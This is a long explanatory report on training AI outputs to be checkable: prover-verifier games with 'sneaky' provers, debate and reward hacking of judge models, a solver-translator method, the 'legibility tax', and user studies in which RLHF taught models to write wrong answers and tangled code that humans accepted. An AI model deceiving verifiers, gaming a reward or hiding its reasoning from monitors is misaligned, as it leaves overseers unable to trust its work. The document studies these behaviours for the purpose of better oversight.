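| Solution | Verifier's score | V′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 3.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| B, incorrect | 1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| C, correct | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
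| D, incorrect | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

In the helpful role, the prover learns to write more solutions like A. It earns a lower reward for C, which is correct but unconvincing, than for B, which is wrong but slightly convincing. This breaks the theorem's first condition on the reward, but the researchers chose it to prioritize convincingness over fitting the role.

The researchers also tried a reward that enforced the condition by giving a fixed penalty to any solution that did not fit its role and the verifier's score to any that did. Training went worse with this reward. The number of steps that the sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier did not rise steadily from round to round, and the two roles soon developed different styles. Throughout training, a very small model could tell which role had written a solution. A verifier can then learn to recognise the style instead of the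 errors, the "tell" that Anil and colleagues had warned about. With the signed reward, the styles also separated in the first round, but by the last round the small model could hardly tell them apart.

The theorem therefore does not cover the reward that worked best. It may be a reason to try the game, but the evidence that the game works has to come from the experiment.

### How training for correctness affected readers

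For comparison, the researchers trained the same prover only to get the right answer. It became much better at the problems, but it wrote longer solutions and solved each question in several ways. Late in training, its solutions were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

To measure the effect on people, the researchers recruited 75 contractors and gave them 45 seconds to judge each solution. The contractors could not use a calculator or scratch paper, and were told they might not have time to read everything. They had to judge the reasoning as well as the answer, and never learned whether they had been right. Each saw about as many correct as incorrect solutions, so someone who accepted everything would have scored about 50%. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and left out four contractors who did no better than chance.

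Contractors could reliably judge solutions that the model wrote before this training. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that the contractors took longer to judge the model's later solutions and made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on questions the model could not reliably solve, where a reviewer would be most useful.

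The training neither rewarded nor penalized the model for being hard to follow, and its writing changed in ways that did not affect the answer. An AI rewarded only when its code passes tests also has no incentive to keep the code readable.

### What the game did for verifiers and people

The verifier became harder to fool from round to round, as the sneaky prover needed more training steps to write wrong solutions that scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. Sharing weights with the helpful role might have weakened the sneaky one, so the researchers also trained separate attackers with only the sneaky role, using three different rewards. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted all three attacks from the second round on, for the full 8,000 steps that the attacks ran. Verifiers with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three until the fifth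 round.

These attacks all worked by training a prover against the verifier's score. They show that the verifier became harder to fool, but Kirchner and colleagues note that a fuller evaluation would include other kinds of attack.

People also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and it solved substantially more problems. Its accuracy gain was about half of what training for correctness alone produced.

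The game let the model improve while keeping its solutions as easy to judge as they had been at the start, but no easier. At the start, the model wrote much like the human mathematicians in its training data. The result is still surprising because the training used no human judgement. The prover learned to satisfy a small model, and this also helped human readers.

### The flawed pilot study

The paper's abstract also reports that people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. This would suggest that people and small verifiers miss the same kinds of error. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence about the helpful prover, because it comes only from an earlier pilot study with 10 contractors and a one-minute limit.

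The contractors in the pilot judged the solutions round by round, starting with the first, over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that practice or fatigue affected the results and call the study "potentially flawed". Practice would normally raise accuracy, but fatigue could have caused the observed fall in accuracy even if the solutions had not become more deceptive.

Other evidence does suggest that the flaws became subtler. The researchers had GPT-4 rate small portions of each sneaky solution. The worst portion's rating stayed low in every round, but the average rating rose, so the rest of the solution was becoming sounder. In one problem OpenAI gives as an example, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that five times nine is 36. In the third, it multiplied Aliya's age by five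 instead of three and reached 75 for the father. Every multiplication is correct, so a reader can find the error only by going back to the question. Similarly, every line of a code change can be correct even though the change doesn't do what someone asked for.

The 75 contractors in the main study did not judge any sneaky solutions. The wrong solutions they judged came from the helpful prover, the starting model and the model trained only for correctness. The best human data therefore cover solutions meant to be correct and don't directly measure soundness, which concerns solutions meant to deceive.

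### Which verifiers failed

The training behaved similarly for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It failed outside that range in two ways:

| Verifier's computing power, relative to the prover | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, with a weak prover whose solutions were hard to follow |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Helpful prover improved, and the sneaky prover needed longer to fool the verifier |
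| Equal | Accurate prover with solutions that were hard to follow, and a verifier that did not become more robust |

With the smallest verifier, the prover answered the question about Shawna's father with repeated statements that it would introduce useful concepts and notation, then concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. The verifier was evidently too weak to distinguish mathematics from text that only sounded like an introduction to it.

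Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier as large as the prover fails because the sneaky prover can predict its mistakes too easily. They also could not rule out that better settings would have made either case work. Developers therefore cannot assume that a small verifier is a good substitute for a person, even on easy problems. The right size may also depend on the task and the prover, and only tests with people would show whether a given verifier had made the output more legible to them.

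A later study is another reason for caution. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) studied debate, in which models argue for opposing answers before a judge, and its title states its main finding. If people and small models respond differently to the same arguments, training a model to give answers that one can check may not prepare it to be checked by the other.

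### From mathematics to code

Hammond and Adam-Day tried several such games on a task closer to code review. For each programming problem, they took two human-written solutions and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one. The median bug changed seven characters, and every bug made the program fail at least one test. GPT-4o played the prover and GPT-4o-mini the verifier, which had to decide whether a program met its description. The researchers trained both models over eight rounds.

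In the main protocol, the verifier can question the prover over several turns instead of judging a single message. Complexity theory gives a reason to expect this to help, because a limited verifier that can ask questions can in principle solve far harder problems than one that only reads a proof. A second version uses two provers that cannot communicate, so the verifier can compare their answers, as a detective does after interviewing two suspects separately.

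These two protocols improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone, and the other protocols helped less. Most of the protocols also reduced the share of programs on which the verifier was wrong in all ten attempts. This measure is useful for review because repeating a check won't catch a fault that the verifier misses every time.

Part of the interactive protocols' advantage may come from a weak baseline. The verifier trained alone had learned to reject too often, because training kept only the cases where it had guessed right. When the researchers replaced some of its guesses with the true labels, its average accuracy rose a lot, while the interactive protocols' accuracy changed little.

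The prover also has a different task than in OpenAI's experiment. It argues about a program that someone else wrote, and does not learn to write programs that are easier to check. No people judged the results. The study therefore supports the idea that a weaker model can learn to question a stronger one about code, but it does not show that training can make AI-written code more legible to human reviewers.

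Other work has kept parts of the original game. Kim and Lee reran a similar version with small open models as a baseline and again found that the prover was less accurate than one trained for correctness alone, but they did not test its solutions on people. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes an idealised game for search agents that reverses the sneaky role. The sneaky agent supplies good evidence that is hard to recognise as good, so the model that reads it learns to reject fewer correct answers. This addresses completeness rather than soundness, which was the purpose of the original sneaky prover.

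### What happens when the author learns to argue

Deception can look harmless if the deceiver has had no practice. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, whose protocol of repeated checks was described earlier, told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend a wrong answer to difficult science questions. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Sonnet and accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%). When the researchers also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 of 198 runs (9.1%), a difference that could be due to chance.

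Haiku accepted 15% of Sonnet's honest wrong answers in the same study. Honest mistakes may be harder to catch because they cluster on questions that are hard for both models, whereas the deceptive prover also had to defend wrong answers to easy questions. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc stress that their rates cover only two styles of deception and are not an upper bound for an adaptive prover. In the OpenAI experiment, the sneaky prover became convincing through thousands of training steps, so a developer who tests a reviewer only with prompted deception could badly underestimate the risk.

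*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) examines this kind of pressure in a larger model. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge model's verdicts provide the reward. The judge was frozen, so it could not learn to resist exploitation. On hard mathematics problems, models that debated each other reached higher peak accuracy than models trained in the ordinary way, and exploited the judge's weaknesses less. A weaker judge was easier to exploit, but an extra round of debate could make up for it.

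The study suggests that an opponent who points out flaws can partly replace the verifier retraining that OpenAI used. The researchers think that models will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them, and in their experiment they limited debaters to 150 words.

Ordinary code review has no opponent. Kirchner and colleagues point out that their verifier also sees one solution at a time, so the setup resembles consultancy, where a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. They cite a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues in which human judges did better with debate than with consultancy. However, the debaters in that study could quote from a text the judges couldn't read, whereas a code reviewer can usually see all the code but has trouble understanding it.

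Training can also fail to produce the behaviour that a theorem predicts. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested a form of debate in which a prover splits a claim into parts and an estimator gives each part a probability of being true. They trained Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters on questions about long texts. The estimator's probabilities did not steadily improve. The prover's behaviour hardly changed during training, and it often split a claim into parts that had little to do with that claim.

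Guan and Hou interpret this as a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn in training. But their models were small and their debates short, so the failure may be due more to the models' limited ability than to the game. The experiment also cannot show whether the protocol would stop a capable deceiver, because the prover barely learned. Still, the result confirms that a developer cannot rely on an equilibrium without testing the models that training produces.

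### Changes to AI systems have no answer key

The OpenAI method requires each training solution to be labeled correct or incorrect. For a school math problem, software can do this by comparing the final number with the known answer. A change to a training method has no known answer to compare against, so the developer's label could be wrong.

Wrong labels would do more harm here than in ordinary testing. Suppose an AI proposes a data loader that passes every test but drops a few rare examples, and the developer labels it correct. If the loader's V′ is +2, the helpful prover gets a reward of +2 instead of −2. If the labels consistently miss this kind of fault, training teaches the prover to write such changes and make them convincing, and teaches the verifier to accept them.

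A developer could get labels by planting faults in changes that people have already checked, as Hammond and Adam-Day did with their bugs, but this would cover only the faults that someone thought to plant. They also required each bug to make a test fail, which excludes faults that the tests miss. Past changes whose effects became clear later could provide more realistic examples, though probably few of rare and serious faults. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned where answers are known will carry over to areas where they aren't known, but they trained on only one dataset and did not test this.

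For some properties, a formal verifier can replace the labels. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) describes a training loop in which a model writes code to a formal specification and Verus, the proof tool discussed earlier, accepts or rejects it. The model therefore gets no reward for a persuasive style, but it also gets none for making its code readable to people.

Another question with an exact answer is whether a training run took place as its developer claims. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a system in which a prover program runs beside the training program and produces a record that anyone can check with little computation. The trainer may be malicious and may control the training script, the data and the storage, but the proposal assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with the virtual machine that produces the record. The check relies on hashes, short digital fingerprints that change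 when the data change, so a verifier does not have to trust the whole run. Such a record could help confirm what went into a set of weights without training the model again, but it would not show that the training had been a good idea.

The human part of the experiment also differs greatly from reviewing changes to AI systems. A solution to a school math problem is a few lines long and contains everything the reader needs. In the earlier Python example, a reviewer could find the fault only by considering the change together with a cache that someone had added before. A verifier given only the change and its explanation would reward a clear explanation and still miss the fault. To teach the prover to mention the cache, the developer would have to give the verifier the surrounding code and include examples where the interaction matters.

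The 45-second limit makes the results hard to apply to a careful review that takes hours. A reader with more time might work out a confusing solution, and legibility would then mainly save effort. But legibility might matter more for longer work, because there is more to work out. The limit is less artificial for reviewers whose workload has doubled, because they have less time for each review.

Even a perfectly legible change would not reveal why the AI proposed it. Kirchner and colleagues separate legibility, which lets a reader verify that an answer is correct, from explainability, which concerns how the model reached it. In their experiment, the verifier scored the model's reasoning itself, which carries the risk of concealment described in the previous section. They suggest training a second model to turn private reasoning into a readable justification.

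The method carries a further risk when it is applied to changes to AI. To train a helpful author of AI code, the developer would also train a sneaky one, whose task is to write faulty changes that reviewers accept. In the OpenAI experiment, the two were the same model with different prompts. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that training powerful provers to mislead weaker verifiers could also lead to the manipulation of people. Kirchner and colleagues think the sneaky prover could supply subtle errors for training models that find flaws. A developer who used it this way would have to keep it away from real code, and would have good reason not to let it share weights with the model that proposes changes.

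## The accuracy cost of legibility: the KAIST translator experiment

OpenAI's prover learned to write solutions that people could check, but it solved fewer problems than a prover trained only to be right. Kim and Lee, of the South Korean research university KAIST, put its accuracy at about 60%, compared with about 80% for the other prover, a legibility tax of about 20 percentage points. In a paper published in February 2026 and revised in June, they described a way to avoid most of this loss. One model solves the problem, and another rewrites the solution so that a weaker reader can check it.

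### Three kinds of tax

The name is a variation on "alignment tax", which EA Forum's *Alignment tax* defines as the additional cost of making an AI aligned, compared with an unaligned one. Jan Leike, a co-author of the OpenAI paper, distinguished three such costs in his 2022 post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

- a performance tax, when the aligned model does worse at some task;
- a development tax, which includes researchers' time, computing and payments to people who give feedback;
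- a time-to-deployment tax, the delay before the model is ready for use.

The 20 points are a performance tax. OpenAI's game also has the other two taxes, because the developer has to train a verifier and then a prover in every round, and pay people to check whether the result is readable. Kirchner and colleagues cite Leike's post when they use the phrase "legibility tax", but the phrase isn't in the post and seems to date from their 2024 paper.

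Leike suggests measuring a performance tax by the extra computing a model needs, when in use, to recover the lost performance. A model that always needs two attempts instead of one pays a tax of 100%. OpenAI's legible prover would pay roughly that in the best case. If its attempts were independent, and someone could always pick out a correct answer, two attempts would raise its accuracy from 60% to 84%:

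1 − 0.4² = 0.84

In practice, when one attempt at a hard problem fails, the others tend to fail too, so the tax would be higher. Picking the correct answer also requires a reliable check, and there usually isn't one for a proposed training method.

The 20-point loss in accuracy is not fixed either. Kirchner and colleagues think their measurement may overstate the loss, because they made the same text serve as both the model's working and its explanation. They could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to follow, though they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

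OpenAI later described a similar tradeoff for a model's private reasoning and called it a "monitorability tax." A smaller model that thinks for longer can match a larger one that thinks briefly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power. OpenAI suggests that developers may have to accept this tradeoff as models take on higher-stakes work.

### Code that became clearer and slower

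Programmers have long faced the same choice. Wei Dai's *zdeflate.cpp* compresses data in Crypto++, a free cryptography library. An earlier version used another programmer's compression code, which had a bug that Dai could not figure out, so he rewrote the code completely. In a note at the top of the file, he describes the result as "less clever, but hopefully more understandable and maintainable".

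Dai later used this example in reply to Daniel Filan, who wanted to train neural networks whose inner workings people could understand. *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018), a notice from his research centre, CHAI, dates Filan's post to June 2018. Dai said his clearer code was significantly slower than the original. He doubted that Filan's approach would work, because understandability takes a lot of effort to judge, and therefore to train for, and lowers performance in other ways. Filan hoped that a simple measurable quantity could stand in for understandability during training.

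The example is one programmer's experience, without timings, but it shows both a cost and a benefit. Dai lost speed but got rid of a bug he had been unable to find in the cleverer code.

### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee first train one model, the solver, solely to get the right answer. They then keep the solver fixed and train a second model, the translator, to turn the solver's rough working into a solution that a verifier can check. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested splitting the work this way, partly because they worried that rewarding a model for readable reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions. Because the solver is fixed, training the translator can't change how the solver reasons.

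The translator plays two roles, as OpenAI's prover did. In its faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer, even when that answer is wrong. In its sneaky role, it is given the correct answer and must argue for a different one. It can reuse the solver's reasoning if the solver made a convincing mistake, or introduce an error of its own.

In outline, the reward for the faithful role works like this:

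| Solver's answer | Translation's answer | Translator's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The same | Rises with the verifier's score |
| Wrong | The same | Falls as the verifier's score rises |
| Right or wrong | Different | A fixed penalty |

The second row is the main change from the original game. A faithful translator must repeat the solver's mistakes. If it also got a higher reward for making them convincing, training would make it good at defending wrong answers, which is the sneaky translator's job. The penalty instead encourages it to make the mistakes easy to see.

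Kim and Lee show that at the game's equilibria the translator is both faithful and checkable. In real training, however, the models could satisfy the same reward if the translator learned to write badly when it detected a likely mistake and the verifier learned to reject bad writing without finding the mistake. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with one of the rewards they tried, under which the two roles quickly developed different styles.

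### The accuracy results

The solver started as Llama 2 with seven billion weights, a small model that Meta released in 2023. Kim and Lee trained it on school mathematics problems and compared four accuracies:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

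The translator gave the same final answer as the solver 99.8% of the time. On these figures, legibility lowered accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point with a translator and by almost 35 points in the ordinary game.

The second loss of accuracy is probably exaggerated. OpenAI's version of the game kept about half of the accuracy gain from training for correctness alone, while Kim and Lee's kept only 27% (12.7 points out of 47.4). Kim and Lee used different models, a different training algorithm and a different loss function for the verifier, and they told the sneaky prover the correct answer to speed up training. They also stopped the ordinary game in its fourth round, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up, but trained the translator for eight.

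The KAIST researchers also found that the helpful prover's accuracy began to fall partway through training, as it had at OpenAI. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this happens because the helpful and sneaky provers share the same weights, so training the sneaky prover to be wrong also affects the helpful one. If so, the decline comes from this training method rather than from writing clearly. A better-trained prover would narrow the translator's lead, but the translator would still lose only a tenth of a point of accuracy.

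The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and a faithful translator repeats those wrong answers. A reviewer needs help to reject them, but the accuracy figures do not measure whether the translations give that help, and no people judged the translations.

### Agreement on the answer is easy

The high agreement rate is weak evidence that the translator preserves the solver's reasoning, because the translator's instructions include the solver's final answer and tell it to end with that answer. A translator could ignore the solver's working, copy the answer and agree every time. The instructions also ask for the same reasoning as the solver's, but a translation with a matching answer could still give an argument that the solver never used.

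One of Kim and Lee's samples shows a related problem. A librarian recorded 42 borrowed books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The trained solver multiplied 42 by 3 to get 126, added yesterday's 42 and answered 168. Before its training, the faithful translator explained each step at length. After eight rounds of training, it gave yesterday's 42 books, calculated today's 126, and then wrote "Answer: 168" without showing the addition.

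The trained sneaky translator gave the same two steps and ended with 126. A reader who compared only the two solutions' calculations would find no difference, and the wrong solution might look tidier because its answer matches its last line. Kim and Lee present the shorter faithful version as an improvement because the earlier one was too wordy. The shorter version is easier to read, but the reader has to supply the step that separates the right answer from the wrong one.

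*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility in the narrow sense, whether a person can follow the text, from coverage, whether the text contains all the reasoning needed. A person can follow the librarian solution, but it leaves out some of the reasoning needed. A single sample doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to have people check the translations before concluding that the tax is gone.

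The translator may also have shifted some of the tax from accuracy to computing, because it writes a second text for every answer. If it is as large as the solver and writes about as much, it doubles the computing needed. That is a tax of 100% by Leike's measure, about the same as the best case for OpenAI's prover with two attempts. A developer could reduce the extra computing by translating only the answers that somebody will review.

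### What a translated code change would have to preserve

For a school mathematics problem, software can compare two numbers to confirm that the translation kept the answer. Kirchner and colleagues say their own method applies wherever there is a finite set of final answers. A change to an AI system has no such set, so a developer would have to decide what the translator must preserve.

For code, the natural thing to preserve in translation is behaviour, so the translator would turn the solver's program into a clearer one that gives the same output for every input. Kirchner and colleagues illustrate the legibility problem with a sorting routine that an AI might write so compactly and efficiently that people struggle to read it. A developer could run the routine and its readable translation on the same lists and compare the results, or look for a proof that they always match.

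The developer would then have to choose which program to use. The readable program might be slower, as Dai's was. If the developer merges the original, the reviewer will have read a different program from the one that runs, and the review will depend on the check that the two are equivalent. That check has to cover side effects as well as outputs.

A change to training data or a reward is harder to translate. Two rewards can give the same scores on every test example and still produce different habits in a model later. The translator could leave the diff untouched and write only the explanation, but then its diff would always match the solver's, whatever the explanation said. Preserving a verdict such as "this change is safe to merge" would have the same problem, because every argument in favour leads to that verdict.

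Suppose an AI deleted training examples because they taught a model to refuse certain requests. A translator that saw only the deletion and some rough notes might wrongly explain that the examples contained errors. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone, since it might never have seen the real reason.

### Whether more accurate models are less legible

The tax might also show up in existing models, if the most accurate ones produce reasoning that is hard for others to use. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) examined 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models, on questions from mathematics competitions, graduate-level science and the logic puzzles in law school admission tests.

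They took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, cut it off at different points, and asked a weaker model to continue from there. The two weaker models had about 1 billion and 3.8 billion weights. Let a(x) be the share of questions that a weaker model answers correctly after it reads the first x% of the reasoning. The main measure, which they call first-order transfer utility, is the average over the whole length:

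transfer utility = ( a(2) + a(4) + … + a(100) ) / 50

A model that stated the answer in its first sentence would score very well on this measure, so a second measure records how evenly the weaker models' first correct answers are spread over the length of the reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues also recalculated the main measure using only the reasoning before the answer first appeared, and the ranking of the models stayed similar.

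| Model | Accuracy | Rank for accuracy, of 12 | Rank for transfer utility, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 1 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 2 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 4 | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 7 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 8 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 12 | 7 |

Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, where −1 would mean that the two always move in opposite directions. Controlling for length barely changed the result. However, the correlation between the 12 models' overall rankings on the two measures is only about −0.17, which could easily be chance with so few models. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for transfer utility, so a fairly accurate model can also be useful to weaker ones.

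Length is a more consistent factor, with longer reasoning generally helping the weaker models more. OpenReasoning-32B, which came second for transfer utility, used an average of 5,716 tokens (words or pieces of words), while Gemma-3-12B used 686. A small model can easily read thousands of extra words, but a human reviewer may not have time, so this measure could favour reasoning that people find tiring.

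The researchers also tested whether transfer utility predicts how well a weak model can judge an argument that may be wrong. In one test, a larger model inserted an error into correct mathematical reasoning. The weak judge's precision (the share of flagged solutions that were wrong) correlated at 0.90 with transfer utility. For the models' natural mistakes, the correlation was 0.87, but it fell to 0.48 after adjustment for length.

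High precision means fewer false alarms, which mainly helps completeness. On the logic puzzles, transfer utility predicted higher precision but not a larger share of errors caught. On the science questions, it predicted neither after the adjustment for length, probably because a small model cannot check a scientific fact it has not learned, however clearly the argument presents it. Reviewers of a new training method may also lack the knowledge they need to check it.

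Scores from three reward models, which rate answers for use in training, were almost unrelated to transfer utility once accuracy was taken into account. Training with such scores would give a model little incentive to show the steps that weaker models need. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the trade-off could come from this lack of incentive and might shrink if developers trained for both accuracy and legibility. Their study cannot settle this, because it compares finished models and does not train any for legibility. It also included no human readers and no closed models, whose companies show only summaries of the reasoning.

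### Why competitors may refuse to pay

A developer has less reason to accept even a small tax if its competitors don't. Leike thinks a performance tax of 10% could be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use a model through an online service can easily switch to another. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted, though he notes the products also differed in other ways.

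Some alignment work makes a product more attractive, so it has a negative alignment tax. People preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Customers might also pay more for code that their own engineers can maintain. They would have less reason to care whether the company's internal training code was readable, since they never see it.

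Leike expects performance taxes to matter less when AI systems do alignment research, because the results benefit everyone and the systems need not compete in a market. If the computing for this research would cost 1% of what it costs to develop the next AI system, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%. Leike thinks even a tenfold or hundredfold tax could be acceptable in some cases, but he warns that the tax could compound if it rose with each generation of systems.

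Many changes to AI systems, however, are meant to make the systems more capable, and a company that makes them more slowly may fall behind. According to EA Forum, the researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two responses to an alignment tax. People can get developers to accept the tax, for example by persuading or coordinating them, or they can try to reduce it. The translator is an attempt to reduce it. A rule requiring every developer to submit legible changes would be a way to get developers to accept it, because no company would lose ground to a rival by complying.

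The competitive argument also leaves out the cost of work that nobody can review. In an invented example, an AI proposes 1,000 changes. If it writes for correctness alone, 800 are good, but reviewers cannot follow any of them and approve them all. If it writes legibly, only 600 are good, but reviewers approve 95% of the good changes and 20% of the bad ones, as with the check in the first section. A translator that worked perfectly would combine the higher accuracy with the better review:

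| Method | Good changes accepted | Bad changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, everything approved | 800 | 200 |
| Legible, with review | 570 | 80 |
| Perfect translation, with review | 760 | 40 |

The legible method loses 230 good changes and blocks 120 bad ones, so it is worthwhile if an average bad change does more than about 1.9 times as much harm as an average good change does good. A slow web page might not meet that threshold, but a fault that corrupted a training run could exceed it many times over.

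The calculation leaves out the time reviewers spend checking legible changes, which blanket approval would save. It also leaves out later repairs, which are harder in code that nobody understands, as Dai found. A company that does its own version of the calculation will probably count only the harm it expects to suffer itself. If a bad change mostly harms the people who use a later model, the company may decide that the loss of accuracy is too large, even when the public would want it to accept that loss.

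## When explanations make people accept wrong answers: the user studies

Legible submissions are worth requiring only if they help reviewers tell good changes from bad ones. Researchers test whether explanations do this by showing people a mix of right and wrong AI answers and recording which they accept.

Both the share of wrong answers that people accept and the share of right answers that they accept matter. If an explanation raises or lowers both, it may only have made people more or less willing to accept answers in general. The share of right answers accepted divided by the share of wrong answers accepted is the ratio used in the first section to measure how strong an approval is as evidence.

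Researchers call it overreliance when someone accepts a wrong answer from an AI. Automation bias is the broader tendency to trust automated systems too much and check them too little.

### Training a model to win approval

Many chat models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to write outputs that get high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder to spot.

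They trained small models, with seven billion weights each, to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
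| Questions, human ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. The students' overall error rate on programs also rose, from 31.3% to 45.7%, so any improvement in recognising correct programs was too small to make up for the wrong ones they accepted.

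Wen and colleagues did not train the programming model on human ratings because they had too few. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with the students' judgements (0.59) almost as strongly as the students' judgements correlated with each other (0.63).

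After training, the model's wrong programs often passed every test a student wrote. They also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that students looked for first. Their logic was more tangled and they had fewer helper functions, so students gave up trying to follow the code and relied on their tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests and the original model's program passed 58.3%, yet the trained model's program passed the student's first test and the original model's program failed it.

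The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness does not explain the result. The reward explains it, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. People could also judge the helpful prover's solutions after OpenAI's prover-verifier training, which took correctness into account too.

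The researchers tried a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. A similar detector had been almost perfect at finding flaws that another model had been deliberately trained to write, but this one did little better than guessing on programs written by the model trained with RLHF. The models are old and the group of programmers was small, but the experiment still matters for anyone who tests reviewers with planted faults, because success at finding those may not carry over to faults that arise from RLHF.

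### Five ways to present an answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared the effects of different kinds of explanation on people who could not easily check the answer. They recruited high school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

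Each person saw eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups:

- the answer alone;
- the answer with the model's full reasoning;
- the answer with a summary of that reasoning, which is closer to what most commercial chatbots show;
- the answer with an argument in its favour, which another model wrote afterwards;
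- the answer with arguments for and against it, also written afterwards.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio | Wrong share of accepted answers ("false trust") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.1 | 47.3% |
| Argument in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.3 | 43.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.3 | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.4 | 41.9% |
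| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.4 | 40.9% |

The last column shows the paper's own measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Palod and colleagues write that reasoning and one-sided arguments increased false trust, but by this measure it was highest in the group that saw no explanation. People in that group were close to guessing, so nearly half of the answers they accepted were wrong. The argument in favour made people accept more wrong answers, but it increased their acceptance of right answers even more.

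Users did best when they saw arguments on both sides. They accepted wrong answers seven points less often and right answers seven points more often. Seeing the full reasoning led to a similar ratio of right to wrong answers accepted, but only because users accepted more right answers; they accepted wrong ones as often as before. A reviewer who mainly fears bad changes would prefer the two-sided arguments.

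However, each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. If the explanation made no difference, a seven-point gap would still arise by chance about three times in ten. With the full reasoning, people accepted right answers about 15 points more often, and that rise is less likely to be due to chance. The study is therefore a reason to try two-sided explanations, but it does not establish that they work.

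The participants also rated how familiar they were with each problem. A code reviewer is probably most like those who thought they might solve a problem with more time. On those problems, participants judged 64.0% of answers correctly with arguments on both sides, 51.8% with a summary of the reasoning and 47.4% with the answer alone. When participants already knew how to solve the problem, they judged 80.0% correctly with the answer alone and 61.5% with arguments on both sides, the lowest accuracy of any format for these problems.

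### When a helpful explanation is a warning sign

After each judgement, the participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. From the paper's figures, one can work out how many wrong answers people caught when they did and did not find the explanation helpful:

| Explanation | Rated helpful | Wrong answers caught when rated helpful | Wrong answers caught when rated unhelpful |
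|---|---|---|---|
| Argument in favour | 83% | 40% | 50% |
| Arguments for and against | 72% | 55% | 50% |
| Summary of reasoning | 64% | 29% | 82% |
| Full reasoning | 57% | 16% | 78% |

People who found the full reasoning helpful caught only about one wrong answer in six. They accepted 87% of all answers, right or wrong. Among people shown arguments on both sides, those who rated the arguments as helpful were no worse at catching wrong answers.

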